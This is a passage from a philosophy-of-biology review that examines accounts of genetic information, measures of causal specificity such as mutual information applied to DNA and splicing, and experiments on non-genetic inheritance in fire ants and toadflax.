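Shea's view is much weaker than Lorenz's idea of a blueprint. For Shea, a gene may affect dozens of traits, but it represents only those for which selection favoured it. It may not produce even those traits outside the conditions in which selection took place. Shea can therefore agree with Oyama that DNA contains no preformed animal while disagreeing with her about information.

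His most demanding condition is that responding to different genomes must be a function of development, not just something that happens. To meet it, he has to show that selection has shaped DNA inheritance for the general task of passing on whichever traits have proved useful. DNA might do this well only because it happens to be chemically stable, so he looks for signs that selection has improved the system, much as a strip of felt under a rock suggests that someone uses the rock as a paperweight.

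One sign is that cells check newly copied DNA and repair mistakes. This can't have evolved only to keep the tissues of large bodies healthy, because single-celled organisms do it too. Another is that the genetic code limits the damage copying errors do to proteins, because the most common errors tend to replace an amino acid with a chemically similar one. In 1998 the biologists Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst estimated that only about one in a million alternative codes would limit the damage better. Griffiths notes that some pairings of codons with amino acids probably arose from chemical attraction between amino acids and early RNAs, but selection could still have shaped the others.

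Many resources that development can't do without fail Shea's test:

- A fruit-fly mother puts RNA and proteins into her eggs, and their concentrations guide the early layout of the embryo. If an experimenter alters them, the offspring may develop differently, but the change goes no further, because what the offspring puts into its own eggs depends on its DNA.
- Changes to a cell's membranes can last for many generations. But they offer only a small range of outcomes, and it is unlikely that selection has shaped membranes for passing on traits in general.
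- Imprinting can also produce lasting differences between lineages. But a new habitat simply replaces the old one, so improvements can't build up.
- The empty shells that hermit crabs live in, and the vitamin C in a primate's diet, are just parts of the environment that these animals have come to rely on.

Two non-genetic factors plausibly pass, chromatin marks and human imitation. Chromatin marks are methylation and other chemical changes to DNA and the proteins that package it. As for imitation, chimpanzees that watch someone obtain a reward leave out the unnecessary steps, while human children, starting between the ages of 3 and 5, copy them even when they can see a quicker way. Such copying could preserve a method of preparing food whose benefits are too slow or too irregular for any one person to notice.

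The case for chromatin marks is weaker than the case for DNA. Shea relies mainly on evidence that inherited marks are widespread and often long-lasting, and he doesn't cite any mechanism, comparable to DNA repair, that improves their copying between generations. Selection for keeping tissues distinct within a single body might also explain much of the machinery that maintains the marks.

Natural selection already explains why horsefly larvae drill spirals, so it is also unclear what semantic content adds. Shea replies, much as Lorenz did in 1965, that this explanation leaves out how a larva with no experience of dry mud prepares for it. The larva relies on its genes, while a water flea solves a similar problem by detecting chemical traces of predators. He thinks biologists can compare the two solutions if they treat both the genes and the traces as sources of information. The comparison is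 useful, but it may need only causal information. After selection, the gene correlates with mud that cracks, as the traces correlate with predators, and Shea himself appeals to this correlation.

### Transmission between generations

Bergstrom and Rosvall argued in *The transmission sense of information* (2008; final version 2011) that Shannon's theory offers more than correlation. If they are right, an account of genetic information may not need semantic content. They take the position of a communications engineer, who has to package a message so that it survives a particular line. For the engineer, source and channel aren't interchangeable. A lamp wired to report a coin toss could also reveal crossed wires, but its function is to report the toss. On their definition, an object conveys information if its function is to reduce a receiver's uncertainty through its sequence.

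They mean transmission from parents to offspring, whereas Griffiths and Gray were discussing how genes and other resources relate to traits. DNA suits this task extremely well. As Shea reports their argument, it is inert, stable and very easy to copy, stores a long sequence in a small space, and can store any sequence.

Stegmann (2013), in *On the 'transmission sense of information'*, examined what "reducing uncertainty" could mean here and what follows from the appeal to function, neither of which is straightforward. A fertilised egg isn't uncertain about anything in the ordinary sense. One could say instead that when an egg receives one of two equally common alleles, uncertainty falls by 1 bit. But it also falls by 1 bit when an egg receives one of two equally common strains of bacteria, and only the references to function and sequence exclude the bacteria.

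The appeal to function faces a version of the CCC problem, since cells copy a new mutation as faithfully as an old gene, even though selection has never favoured the mutation for anything. Bergstrom and Rosvall can reply that the function belongs to DNA inheritance as a whole, but their account then depends on the same evidence as Shea's, such as proofreading and repair. Shea thinks the two accounts belong together, because transmitting information makes no sense without a message that has content. An engineer might disagree, since a telephone line can transmit meaningless signals as well as meaningful ones.

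Even if the account succeeds, it applies only to inheritance. It gives a good reason to say that parents send their offspring a sequence, but someone could fully accept both it and Oyama's description of how an embryo grows.

### The genome as a generative model

The geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney try to cover development as well in *The Genomic Code*, a 2024 preprint published in *Trends in Genetics* in 2025. They think "blueprint" and "program" suggest too direct a match between parts of the genome and parts of the animal or steps in its growth. They also find the view of the genome as one resource among many, which they credit to DST, "decidedly vague".

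Their alternative comes from the autoencoder, a kind of artificial neural network. Suppose a researcher trains one on photographs of horses with 10,000 pixels each. An encoder reduces each photograph, through progressively narrower layers, to say 50 numbers. A decoder then expands those numbers into a picture. Training adjusts the connections in both halves to make the picture as close as possible to the original. Because 50 numbers can't record every pixel, the network has to capture general regularities in how horses look. The 50 numbers are called latent variables, and usually no single one corresponds to a leg or a mane. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a range of probable values for each number and the decoder works from a random draw, so it can produce pictures of horses that never existed.

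Mitchell and Cheney propose that evolution acts as the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and development is the decoder. In chemical terms, they say, DNA directly encodes how strongly molecules bind to one another. If the protein made from one gene binds near a second gene, it raises or lowers that gene's activity, and the strength of the binding acts like the weight of a connection in a neural network. Selection changes these weights over many generations. Together the weights restrict what cells are likely to do, and much of the rest of development results from the physics of folding proteins and moving tissues, which DNA doesn't need to describe.

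They compare the result to a picture that Waddington published in 1957. In it, a ball representing a cell rolls down a landscape whose valleys lead to different cell types. Under the landscape, ropes tied to pegs pull the surface into shape. Each peg represents a gene. Each gene pulls at several places, and several genes pull at each place.

This explains why breeders can often change one trait without shifting the average of the others, even though most traits depend on many genetic variants and most variants affect several traits. That is hard to explain if the genome is a blueprint. Models that generate pictures of faces are similar. Researchers can make a face older or add glasses without changing much else, because combinations of latent variables, rather than single ones, act as separate controls. There is also some evidence that a small code can hold useful abilities. *Encoding innate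 ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) describes compressing the connections of an artificial network into a much smaller "genome". The network unpacked from this genome performed well before any further training.

The model seems more vulnerable to the source and channel argument. A decoder trained on horses and another trained on chairs will produce different pictures from the same 50 numbers, and the difference carries information about the decoder. Much of what the network has learned about horses in general is in the decoder's connections, while the 50 numbers mainly determine which horse appears. If DNA is like the numbers and the cell is like the decoder, the comparison supports parity more than gene privilege.

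Mitchell and Cheney reply that the genome also contains the recipe for its own decoder. As an embryo grows, it makes new proteins and new types of cell that read the DNA in new ways. But the first decoder is the egg, which already contains proteins and chromatin marks. Mitchell and Cheney point out that these depend on the DNA of the previous generation. That DNA, however, was active in cells that came from an earlier egg, so following the chain backwards never leads to a genome that produced its decoder alone.

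Shea's fruit fly example is a better argument for treating the two differently. Altering the proteins in an egg affects one generation, while altering the DNA can affect all the generations that follow. But this difference concerns inheritance and doesn't depend on the comparison with autoencoders. It also has exceptions, because changes to membranes and some chromatin marks can be inherited too. Most animals begin as a single cell, and the biologist Antony Jose (2018) argues that whatever an organism needs to perpetuate itself must pass through this stage, including information in molecular assemblies that don't depend on DNA sequence.

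Mitchell and Cheney concede much of this. They allow that one could, in the spirit of DST, treat the genome and the fertilised egg together as the generative model, with DNA as its compressed part. They still think it apt to call the genome a store of information about the organism's form. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) follows the broader reading, applying the term "generative model" to the genomic bottleneck combined with gene regulation and development. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank keeps closer to the narrower reading. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026), he writes that natural selection encodes learned information in the genome, and considers when that information will also work in changed conditions.

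Mitchell and Cheney's case for speaking of stored information about form ultimately depends on evolution having trained the model. They rely on this when they describe cancer as a state that the network can fall into although selection never favoured it. Their position is very close to Maynard Smith's proposal of 2000, though they describe how genes act much better. It faces the same difficulty as his, because selection has also adjusted things other than genes that parents pass on.

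### Which factors each account admits

| Account | Carries information | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited heredity (Maynard Smith and Szathmáry) | DNA and human language | Methylation, imprinting, membranes |
| Selected function (Maynard Smith, as Griffiths applies it) | DNA, methylation, imprinting and other evolved means of inheritance | Sunlight; new mutations |
| Code for proteins (Godfrey-Smith) | DNA that codes for proteins, and its RNA copies | DNA that only regulates genes; everything non-genetic |
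| Inherited representations (Shea) | DNA; probably chromatin marks and human imitation | Imprinting, membranes, proteins in the egg, habitats |
| Transmission (Bergstrom and Rosvall) | DNA, and anything else with the function of informing a receiver by its sequence | Membranes, temperature, sunlight |
| Generative model (Mitchell and Cheney) | DNA; on the broader reading, the egg as well | Physical laws and the wider environment |

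Sunlight carries causal information about how a plant grows, but it fails every test in the table. These accounts therefore don't support parity among all developmental resources. They don't restore the old division between genes and other resources either. Only Godfrey-Smith's account clearly excludes everything except nucleic acids, and it does so by holding that they code only for proteins, not for limbs or behaviour.

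The accounts disagree most about methylation and imprinting. Griffiths requires only that selection shaped them, while Shea also requires a system that can pass on many different traits and let improvements accumulate. By Shea's standard, methylation may qualify and imprinting doesn't. Human culture meets that standard better than either, since language has unlimited heredity and imitation plausibly satisfies Shea's conditions. Children acquire both through their upbringing, which makes it hard to use a theory of information to separate a child's genes from that upbringing.

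## Measuring how specific a cause is, 2006 to 2026

A defender of gene privilege can also argue that genes are a special kind of cause, without appealing to information. Most philosophers who argue this way start from the interventionist account of causation, which the American philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. On this account, X is a cause of Y if changing X from outside would, in suitable conditions, change Y. Turning a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle isn't a cause of storms, however closely its position correlates with them.

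On this account, DNA and polymerase are both causes of the RNA a cell makes, because intervening on the DNA changes the RNA and so does removing the polymerase. This seems at first to favour parity. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, accepted that both are causes but looked for a difference between them that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Such a difference would refute Millean parity.

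### Actual difference makers

At any moment a bacterium contains many RNA molecules with different sequences. The stretches of DNA they were copied from also differ in sequence, but the same kind of polymerase copied them all. Waters therefore calls DNA the actual difference maker for RNA sequence in this population of molecules, and polymerase only a potential one. Removing the enzyme would change the result, but it doesn't account for any difference among the existing molecules.

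His definition requires that the effect vary within some population and that variation in the cause account for all of that variation. Members with the same state of the cause must have the same state of the effect, and an intervention that gave every member the same state of the cause must remove the differences in the effect. A cause that accounts for only some of the variation is *an* actual difference maker, but not *the* actual difference maker. Early geneticists worked with populations that fit the stricter definition, such as fruit flies that differed in eye colour because they had different alleles of one gene, while nothing else that affects eye colour varied.

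Someone has to choose the population, however, and Waters expected critics to say that this brings human interests back in. He answered that the choice only settles which effect a biologist wants to explain, and that the facts then determine its cause. Robert Northcott, in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (2009), thinks the choice also limits the possible causes. A fly's eye colour might depend both on its allele and on whether a certain protein is available later. If a biologist chooses a population in which every fly has the protein, she excludes the protein as a possible cause by not letting it vary. Northcott accepts that the allele is then the actual difference maker as a matter of fact, and that geneticists may sometimes be right to study only the allele. He denies that this refutes parity, because on any interventionist theory the facts determine the causes once someone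 has fixed what may vary.

This is a good objection to the claim that interests play no part. It is less of a problem for a biologist studying the bacteria in a pond, because she chose the pond but not how much the bacteria's DNA sequences vary or how little their polymerase varies.

Stegmann raised a different problem, which Weber (2017) discusses in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*. In 1961 the biochemists Heinrich Matthaei and Marshall Nirenberg added poly-U, an artificial RNA whose only base is uracil, to the contents of broken bacterial cells. The mixture made chains of a single amino acid, phenylalanine, which showed that the codon UUU corresponds to phenylalanine. All the templates had the same sequence, so by Waters's definition the RNA was not an actual difference maker. Yet it seems natural to say that poly-U determined the order of amino acids in those chains, just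 as messenger RNA does in a living cell. Weber adds an example from nature, the precursors of red blood cells, which make only one protein, haemoglobin.

Waters responds to such cases by saying that if nucleic acids never varied, people might think of them as a mere scaffold on which cells assemble protein. That may explain how biologists came to speak of RNA as they do, but it doesn't explain what the RNA was doing in the test tube. A defender could instead enlarge the population to include tubes with some other RNA, in which the mixture doesn't make phenylalanine chains. The template is then an actual difference maker again, but only because someone has created a population in which it varies, which was Northcott's complaint.

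Waters's argument for DNA is harder to make for animals and plants than for bacteria. Animal and plant cells splice RNA in different ways, so the molecules that control splicing are also actual difference makers. To keep a special place for DNA, Waters added that it is a more specific cause than those molecules.

### Dials and switches

In Woodward's *Causation in Biology* (2010), a cause is specific if it has many possible states, most of them lead to different states of the effect, and few states of the effect are out of reach. A radio's tuning dial has a more specific influence on what the radio plays than its on-off switch does, because each position of the dial can bring in a different station, while the switch only turns the sound on or off. DNA resembles the dial, because every change of base gives a different RNA, while polymerase resembles the switch.

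In 2006 Weber proposed that Crick's central dogma is a claim about causal specificity. On his account, a cause is more specific when it has more states that make a difference to the effect, and when the match between cause and effect is closer to one-to-one. DNA and its first RNA copy match one-to-one because of base pairing. The match between messenger RNA and protein is looser, since several codons can correspond to the same amino acid. Splicing is also somewhat specific, but even a gene with several hundred splice forms has far fewer of them than a stretch of DNA has possible sequences. Weber suggests that causes might lie on a continuum of specificity, which would be an alternative both to parity and to the old division of the cell into parts that carry information and parts that merely read it.

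A continuum of specificity has no dividing line, so it is consistent with Griffiths and Gray's denial that developmental resources come in two kinds. Weber found that DNA and its RNA copies are not alone at the most specific end. If they were, a defender of gene privilege might still be content. Transfer RNAs (tRNAs) carry amino acids to the ribosome and match each one with its codon. If the tRNA for UUU carried serine instead of phenylalanine, poly-U would yield chains of serine. If someone could also exchange the tRNAs after each amino acid was added, the same poly-U could yield any chain of that length. The tRNAs would then control the sequence as finely as the template does. Nobody could do this in practice, but interventionists judge causes only by what would happen if somebody did.

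### Specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, gave the idea a number. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, but with one change:

I(Ĉ;E) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

C is the cause and E the effect. The hat over C means that an experimenter sets the cause to a value instead of observing it. Unlike ordinary mutual information, the measure therefore depends on the direction of influence. For example, a lamp might report a coin toss by showing green for heads. Forcing the lamp to show green doesn't turn the coin to heads, so the lamp scores 0 as a cause of the toss, while the coin scores 1 bit as a cause of the lamp's colour.

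Griffiths and colleagues tried the measure on a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA. An even simpler model can show how the measure behaves. In it, a test tube contains one of four equally likely templates, each of which gives a different RNA. Polymerase is present with probability p, and without it no RNA forms.

Setting the template removes 2 bits of uncertainty about the product if polymerase is present, and none if it is absent. If polymerase is present with probability p, the template therefore scores 2p bits on average. Polymerase has only two states, and the presence or absence of RNA always shows which state it was in, so polymerase scores H(p), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

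| Probability of polymerase | Template | Polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.8 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.2 bits | 0.47 bits |

The top row corresponds to Waters's bacterium, where polymerase is always present. In the bottom row, only one tube in ten contains polymerase, so most of the uncertainty about the result is about whether any RNA will form. Polymerase therefore scores more than twice as high as the template, although the chemistry is the same in every tube.

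The template's score also depends on how common each template is. Suppose polymerase is always present, 97 per cent of the tubes contain the same template, and each of the other three templates is in 1 per cent of the tubes. The template now scores 0.24 bits instead of 2, although replacing it would still change the RNA in any tube. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that the specificity of a cause is not well defined until someone assigns a probability to each of its states.

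The tie at p = 0.5 is also partly due to the small number of templates. If the templates are random and ten bases long, they score 20p bits, while polymerase still can't score more than 1 bit. The two scores are then equal only if polymerase is present in about one tube in 390,000. The large number of possible DNA sequences gives DNA a real advantage, but only where many of them occur or where there is a good reason to count sequences that don't.

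So the dispute moved to which probabilities to assign to the states of a cause. One option, which fits Woodward's definition, is to treat every possible state as equally likely. Griffiths and colleagues also considered the states that occur in an actual population, in the spirit of Waters, and the states that are both possible and biologically relevant, as Weber had proposed in 2013.

### Splicing as a rival to DNA

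The fruit fly gene *Dscam* shows how much this choice matters. Its protein sits on the surface of nerve cells and seems to help them interact with each other. The gene has four groups of alternative exons, with 12, 48, 33 and 2 members, and the cell keeps one exon from each group, so 38,016 forms of the RNA are possible. If all of them are equally likely, splicing scores about 15.2 bits. Griffiths and colleagues compared this with the score for DNA among the nerve cells of one fly's brain. These cells all have the same *Dscam* gene, so the DNA scores 0 and, by Waters's definition, isn't an actual difference maker among them.

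Splicing on this scale is rare, but Griffiths and colleagues found that splicing was slightly more specific than DNA in less extreme cases too. Humans have two genes related to *Dscam*, with three splice forms each. Splicing scores 1.6 bits and DNA scores 1 bit, because an RNA can come from either gene. In a large class of vertebrate proteins that hold cells together, about 100 genes have roughly 150 splice forms each, which gives 7.2 bits for splicing and 6.6 for DNA.

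These figures are for the case where all the splice forms are equally common, because there were no good data on how common each one is. Weber objects in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (2017) that this makes it unclear what the figures mean for any actual population. If half of the *Dscam* RNAs in a brain had the same form and the rest were spread evenly over the others, splicing would score 8.6 bits instead of 15.2. The DNA would still score 0, so in this case the objection affects only the size of the gap.

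It is also unclear whether splicing should count as one cause. In 2013 Griffiths and Stotz argued that the exact sequence of a gene's product depends on many factors that the cell brings together, including regulatory DNA, the proteins that act on it and signals from the environment. They called this distributed specificity. The philosopher Margaret Farrell, in *Causal selection in context* (2025), replies that they use "specificity" differently from Waters, who meant a relation between one cause and one effect. Griffiths and Stotz instead start from the product and ask what accounts for its sequence. Some of the factors on their list may have only a few states that matter. Farrell concludes that their evidence doesn't reveal other highly specific causes alongside DNA, but shows that there is often no such cause.

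Ten switches with two positions each illustrate her distinction. Together they can select any of 1,024 products, so they score 10 bits if all the settings are equally likely, but each switch scores only 1. A stretch of DNA is similar, since a single base can score at most 2 bits. Whether DNA scores higher than splicing therefore depends partly on what one adds together. It makes sense to add up the bases because they are parts of one molecule that the cell copies as a whole, whereas the factors that control splicing belong to many different molecules. This favours DNA, but it doesn't show that any one base has finer control than a splicing factor.

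### Biologically normal interventions

In his reply to Griffiths and colleagues, Weber proposes to count only biologically normal interventions when measuring specificity. Natural processes must be able to produce the same change with non-negligible probability, and the organism must be able to go on functioning afterwards. He rejects measuring actual variation because it changes from one population to the next, which makes general comparisons difficult. He also rejects counting every possible state, because tRNAs that someone exchanges at every step would then be as specific as DNA.

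Weber takes the idea from a study of everyday causal judgements by Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe. In their example, a student drinks until late and fails a test the next day. She would have avoided the F if she had drunk less or if a lion had eaten her teacher, but only the first possibility is worth her attention. Weber says biologists want to know how organisms stay alive and reproduce, so they similarly consider changes that living things actually undergo. These include a mutation in one gene and ordinary changes in splicing, but not exchanging tRNAs at every step of translation. Changing the tRNAs permanently wouldn't qualify either, because that would also alter the cell's other proteins and kill the cell.

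With this restriction in place, Weber compares DNA with splicing. A coding sequence of 999 bases specifies 333 amino acids. If each position could hold any of the 20 amino acids, DNA would score about 1,440 bits, but nearly all of those proteins will never exist. So he counts only the proteins that could result from changing two amino acids, which he thinks could easily happen within a few generations. There are 55,278 ways to choose the two positions and 20 × 20 ways to fill them, giving about 22 million possibilities, or 24.4 bits. This is already more than the 15.2 bits for *Dscam*.

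The figure is a little high for the point mutations he has in mind, because changing one base can't turn every amino acid into every other. Changing two of the 999 bases can produce about 4.5 million sequences, or 22.1 bits. Some of these leave the protein unchanged, but DNA is still much more specific by this measure.

Griffiths and colleagues had suggested that the splicing machinery also evolves, and so has its own unused possibilities. Weber disagrees. The machinery recognises an intron by short signals in the RNA. If it evolved to recognise different signals, the existing RNA would be very unlikely to contain a full set of them, and splicing would stop. Mutations could create new signals, but he counts those as changes in DNA. This separates the two causes fairly, because he is measuring what splicing can do with a given RNA.

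The idea of normality in Weber's longer paper may already favour genes. His examples of natural processes there are mutation, copying errors and the movement of DNA from one place in the genome to another, and he extends the list to "all known natural causes of genetic variation". Read literally, this excludes a hot summer or a change of diet from the comparison. His shorter paper avoids the problem by requiring only a natural process. As long as the effect is the sequence of a protein, DNA would be the more specific cause under either wording, since neither diet nor temperature has millions of states that each produce a different protein.

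He also makes an exception for DNA by counting lethal mutations, which fail his second condition. To include them, he imagines that something else makes up for the lost function, but he doesn't do the same for tRNAs. He defends this by arguing that a lethal mutation is much closer to normal life than a genetic code that changes at every step. He didn't need the exception, because even if nine out of ten of his double changes were lethal and he left them out, DNA's score would fall by only 3.3 bits.

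The probabilities are harder to defend. The figure of 24.4 bits assumes that the 22 million possibilities are equally likely, although almost all offspring inherit the original sequence. If each base has a 1 in 100 million chance of changing in a generation, roughly the human rate, the chance that any of the 999 bases will change is about 1 in 100,000, and the DNA scores about 0.0003 bits. Weber can reply that he is measuring the range of alternatives, not how often they occur. But then someone has to decide how rare a mutation can be before it is ignored, and DNA scores higher than splicing only if quite rare mutations count.

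The argument isn't circular, then, but it suits some questions better than others. To explain why two nerve cells in the same fly have different Dscam proteins, a biologist has to look at splicing. Mutations that might have happened to the fly's ancestors don't help with that question, but they are relevant to what could have given the fly a different set of Dscam proteins from its parents. Developmental systems theorists are largely concerned with development, in which cells with the same DNA become different, so the comparison by Griffiths and colleagues is more useful to them.

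Weber reports another objection, from the philosopher Frédérique Théry, that parity was a claim about how the whole phenotype develops, while Weber discusses only proteins. He answers that making proteins is part of development, so genes with a special role in making proteins also have a special role in development. This is true, but it gives genes no more than Godfrey-Smith already had when he argued that they code for proteins but for nothing beyond them.

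Janella Baxter questions whether biologists care only about normal interventions. In *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* (2019), she says philosophers should also consider what biologists can explain only with technology. As Farrell reports her argument, geneticists often make highly abnormal changes in the laboratory, which lead to new techniques and can also explain things. The poly-U experiment supports her, because Matthaei and Nirenberg had broken up the bacteria beforehand, so the tube contained no living organism that could have gone on functioning.

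### Permissive and instructive causes

Biologists who study embryos draw a contrast similar to the one between switch and dial. They call a cause permissive if it merely allows cells to do what they were already prepared to do, and instructive if it affects which of several things they do. The fly's master control gene *eyeless* looks permissive, because the eye's structure depends on what many other genes and the surrounding cells do afterwards. Anyone who equates genes with instructions would have to explain why this gene is so much like a switch.

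Woodward suggested that causal specificity might clarify the distinction between instructive and permissive causes. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, explored this with information-theoretic measures and concluded that the specificity of a single cause is not enough to separate the two. In the example of the four templates, polymerase is permissive whatever the value of p, because it never affects which RNA forms, yet it scores higher than the template when p is 0.1. The measure works better when applied only to the tubes that contain RNA, where the template accounts for 2 bits of difference and polymerase for none, regardless of how often polymerase was present.

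In 2019 the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat argued that mutual information captures only one of the things Woodward meant by specificity. It measures how finely a cause controls its effect, but not how close the two come to a one-to-one match. For example, one radio dial might have 8 positions for 8 different stations, and another might have 16 positions, with each station appearing twice. If all positions are equally likely, the mutual information between position and station is 3 bits for both dials. But someone who hears a station on the second radio can't tell which of two positions its dial is in. The genetic code is like the second dial because most amino acids are encoded by more than one codon.

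Bourrat's alternative, variation of information, adds up the uncertainty that remains in each direction:

VI(C;E) = H(C|E) + H(E|C)

Variation of information is 0 for the dial with 8 positions and 1 bit for the dial with 16, and a lower number means a closer match. He also argued, in reply to Calcott, that comparing causes by both measures does capture the difference between permissive and instructive causes. But variation of information also depends on the chosen probabilities. For the four templates, it is 0 when polymerase is always present and about 2.3 bits when polymerase is present in one tube out of ten.

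### Tadpoles, diets and the choice of questions

DNA scores highest in these comparisons when the effect is an RNA or a protein. Farrell looks at traits further from the gene, which the environment can also control finely. The ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea exposed wood frog tadpoles to gradually increasing risk from predatory beetles. They varied the number of beetles and the amount of prey the beetles ate, and several measurements of the tadpoles' bodies changed in small steps with the risk. Predator density is therefore a specific cause in Woodward's sense, and an actual difference maker among these tadpoles. It isn't as specific as a long stretch of DNA can be, since an experiment with eight levels of risk could give at most 3 bits. But a tadpole's size is a different effect from the sequence of an RNA, and a biologist can infer little about how finely a gene controls size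 from how finely it controls the RNA.

Genetic causes can also be coarse. A person either has the Huntington's mutation or doesn't, and Farrell treats the disease as equally all-or-nothing, so the mutation works more like a switch. Yet biology textbooks present Huntington's as a typical genetic disease. Farrell's main example is phenylketonuria, in which a mutation prevents the body from breaking down phenylalanine from food. Without treatment, which is mainly a restricted diet, the disease causes severe cognitive impairment. Its severity increases by fine degrees with the amount of phenylalanine a person eats, but is only loosely related to which mutation the person has. Diet is therefore the more specific cause of the symptoms' severity, but people still call the disease genetic.

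Waters can answer part of this. Nearly everyone eats phenylalanine and few people have the mutation, so in the general population the mutation explains who falls ill. Among people with the mutation, diet explains much of the variation in severity. The usual name for the disease reflects the question of who gets it, and Waters's account identifies the right cause for that question. But this answer relies on actual difference making, not specificity. Farrell notes that Waters has since limited explanations based on specificity to effects close to DNA within the cell.

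Farrell is more interested in why biologists ask the questions they do. The philosopher Lauren Ross had argued that scientists' interests set an aim, such as controlling a disease, and the facts then determine which causes serve it. Farrell objects that the aims already depend on which causes scientists know how to find and manipulate. Geneticists with good tools for changing DNA will look for effects that they can explain by changing DNA. She cites Helen Longino's finding that researchers on human behaviour tend to take up the work of others who use the same approach. A philosopher who finds many specific genetic causes in biology's successful explanations may therefore have a biased sample, because nobody has developed the explanations that would need other tools.

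Waters hoped that DNA's causal properties would help explain why so much research centres on it. Farrell thinks it is closer to the truth that the focus on genes led philosophers to notice those properties. Longino's evidence comes from one field, and it can't show how many other explanations biologists have missed. Waters's and Farrell's accounts may also be compatible. Farrell observes that many genetic tools exploit the pairing of complementary strands of DNA and RNA. The same one-to-one match makes DNA a very specific cause of RNA, so specificity may be part of the reason geneticists have such good tools.

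## Experiments on inheritance beyond the DNA sequence, 1993 to 2026

Measures of specificity compare how causes act within a cell or an organism, but parity is also a claim about inheritance. Griffiths and Gray used birds that imprint on a habitat or a host to argue that lineages can differ and evolve because of something other than DNA. To support this with an experiment, researchers must find a difference between organisms that parents pass on, that lasts for several generations after its original cause has gone, that affects a trait, and that is not caused by a difference in DNA sequence.

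If a pregnant mouse eats a poor diet, the diet can act directly on her, on her fetuses, and on the germ cells inside those fetuses, which will become the eggs or sperm that produce her grandchildren. Her great-grandchildren are therefore the first generation that can show inheritance without exposure. *Transgenerational Epigenetic and Phenotypic Inheritance Across Five Generations in Sheep* calls effects on the exposed generations intergenerational and effects on later generations transgenerational.

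The condition about DNA is often the hardest to meet. A methylation pattern may recur in every generation only because a nearby DNA sequence causes it to form. It would then look like a second system of inheritance, although it is an effect of the inherited DNA.

### Fire ants

Developmental systems theorists lost one of their examples, the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*. It lives in two kinds of colony, one with a single egg-laying queen and one with several. Young winged queens from the two kinds are much alike when they become adults, but those in single-queen colonies grow heavier and fatter as they mature. In *Phenotypic plasticity and "cultural transmission" of alternative social organizations*, Keller and Ross (1993) moved young queens between colonies and found that the difference depended largely on the kind of colony in which a queen matured. Her weight and fat then limit how she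 can reproduce, so each kind of colony tends to perpetuate itself. Griffiths cited the paper in 2001.

In 1993, Keller and Ross had already noticed that a single gene seemed to affect how queens matured in colonies with several queens. Ross and Keller's *Genetic control of social organization in an ant* (1998) attributed the difference between single-queen and multiple-queen colonies to one stretch of the genome, marked by the gene *Gp-9*, which has two variants, B and b. If all workers in a colony have two copies of B, they accept only one queen, who must also have two copies of B. If some workers have one copy of each variant, the colony accepts several queens, but only those with one copy of each.

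In 2013 Wang, Wurm and colleagues, in *A Y-like social chromosome causes alternative colony organization in fire ants*, measured how much DNA is inherited with *Gp-9*. Male ants hatch from unfertilised eggs, so each has a single set of chromosomes, which shows what his mother passed on. Among 92 sons of a queen with both variants, 285 of 2,796 DNA markers never separated from *Gp-9*. Combining several families, Wang and colleagues estimated that the linked block spans 12.7 million bases and contains at least 616 genes. Much of the block is reversed in the b version, which helps prevent the two versions from exchanging pieces, so ants inherit the whole block, called a supergene, as if it were one gene.

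The apparent cultural difference between lineages was largely a genetic difference among the queen's nestmates, so the case fails as an example of non-genetic inheritance. Moving a queen to another colony separates the effect of her own genes from the effect of the colony, but the colony's effect includes the effect of the other ants' genes.

The social environment is still part of the explanation. In a later experiment, reported in *Experimental conversion of colony social organization by manipulation of worker genotype composition*, Ross and Keller changed the proportion of workers with the b variant. Colonies with fewer than 5 per cent of these workers behaved like single-queen colonies, and colonies with more than 10 per cent behaved like multiple-queen colonies. Just above 10 per cent, nearly nine in ten workers lack the variant but live in a colony that accepts several queens. *Genome-Wide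 Expression Patterns and the Genetic Architecture of a Fundamental Social Trait* therefore treats the genotypes of nestmates as part of an ant's social environment.

A more recent paper, *Supergene regulation of ant social organization*, examines how a supergene variant carried by workers shifts a growing colony towards having several queens, and notes that similar supergenes control social structure in at least five separate lineages of ants. Wang and colleagues also think that in the fire ant's ancestors the number of queens probably varied without any genetic difference, as it probably still does in many other ants. The 1993 result about how queens mature still holds and supports Oyama's view of development, but it no longer supports a claim about what lineages inherit.

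### Toadflax

Normal flowers of the common toadflax, *Linaria vulgaris*, have mirror-image left and right halves and a single spur. In the eighteenth century Carl Linnaeus described a form, now called peloric, whose flowers are radially symmetrical and have five spurs. In 1999 plant geneticists in Norwich traced the difference to a gene called *Lcyc*, which is normally active in the upper part of the young flower. In peloric plants it was inactive and heavily methylated. They found no difference in the coding sequence or the 930 bases before it, and only one changed base beyond the end of the gene.

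Researchers crossed a peloric plant with a normal one, and the offspring looked essentially normal. Crosses among five of these offspring produced 39 plants, 5 of them fully peloric. The changed base showed which grandparent each copy of the gene came from. Of the plants tested, all four peloric ones had two copies from the peloric grandparent, and all 16 normal ones had at least one copy from the normal grandparent. The silenced gene had therefore passed through a generation of normal-looking plants.

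The best evidence that methylation silenced the gene, and wasn't just a side effect of an undetected mutation, came from peloric plants that later grew branches with nearly normal flowers. Cuttings from those branches had lost much of the methylation on *Lcyc*, and the gene was active again. Branches of one plant ordinarily have the same DNA, although the researchers couldn't exclude the loss of a piece shorter than 200 bases.

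*The influence of DNA sequence on epigenome-induced pathologies* raises a different objection, that the gene's sequence may predispose it to silencing, because the silenced gene always has the base G at the tagged position, never the more common A. This pattern is weak evidence in the Norwich crosses, because every silenced copy came from the same peloric plant and would have had the G whether or not it affected silencing. The reverting branches also show that the G isn't enough to keep the gene silent. It could still make silencing more likely, in which case DNA would partly explain why some wild lineages produce peloric flowers and others don't.

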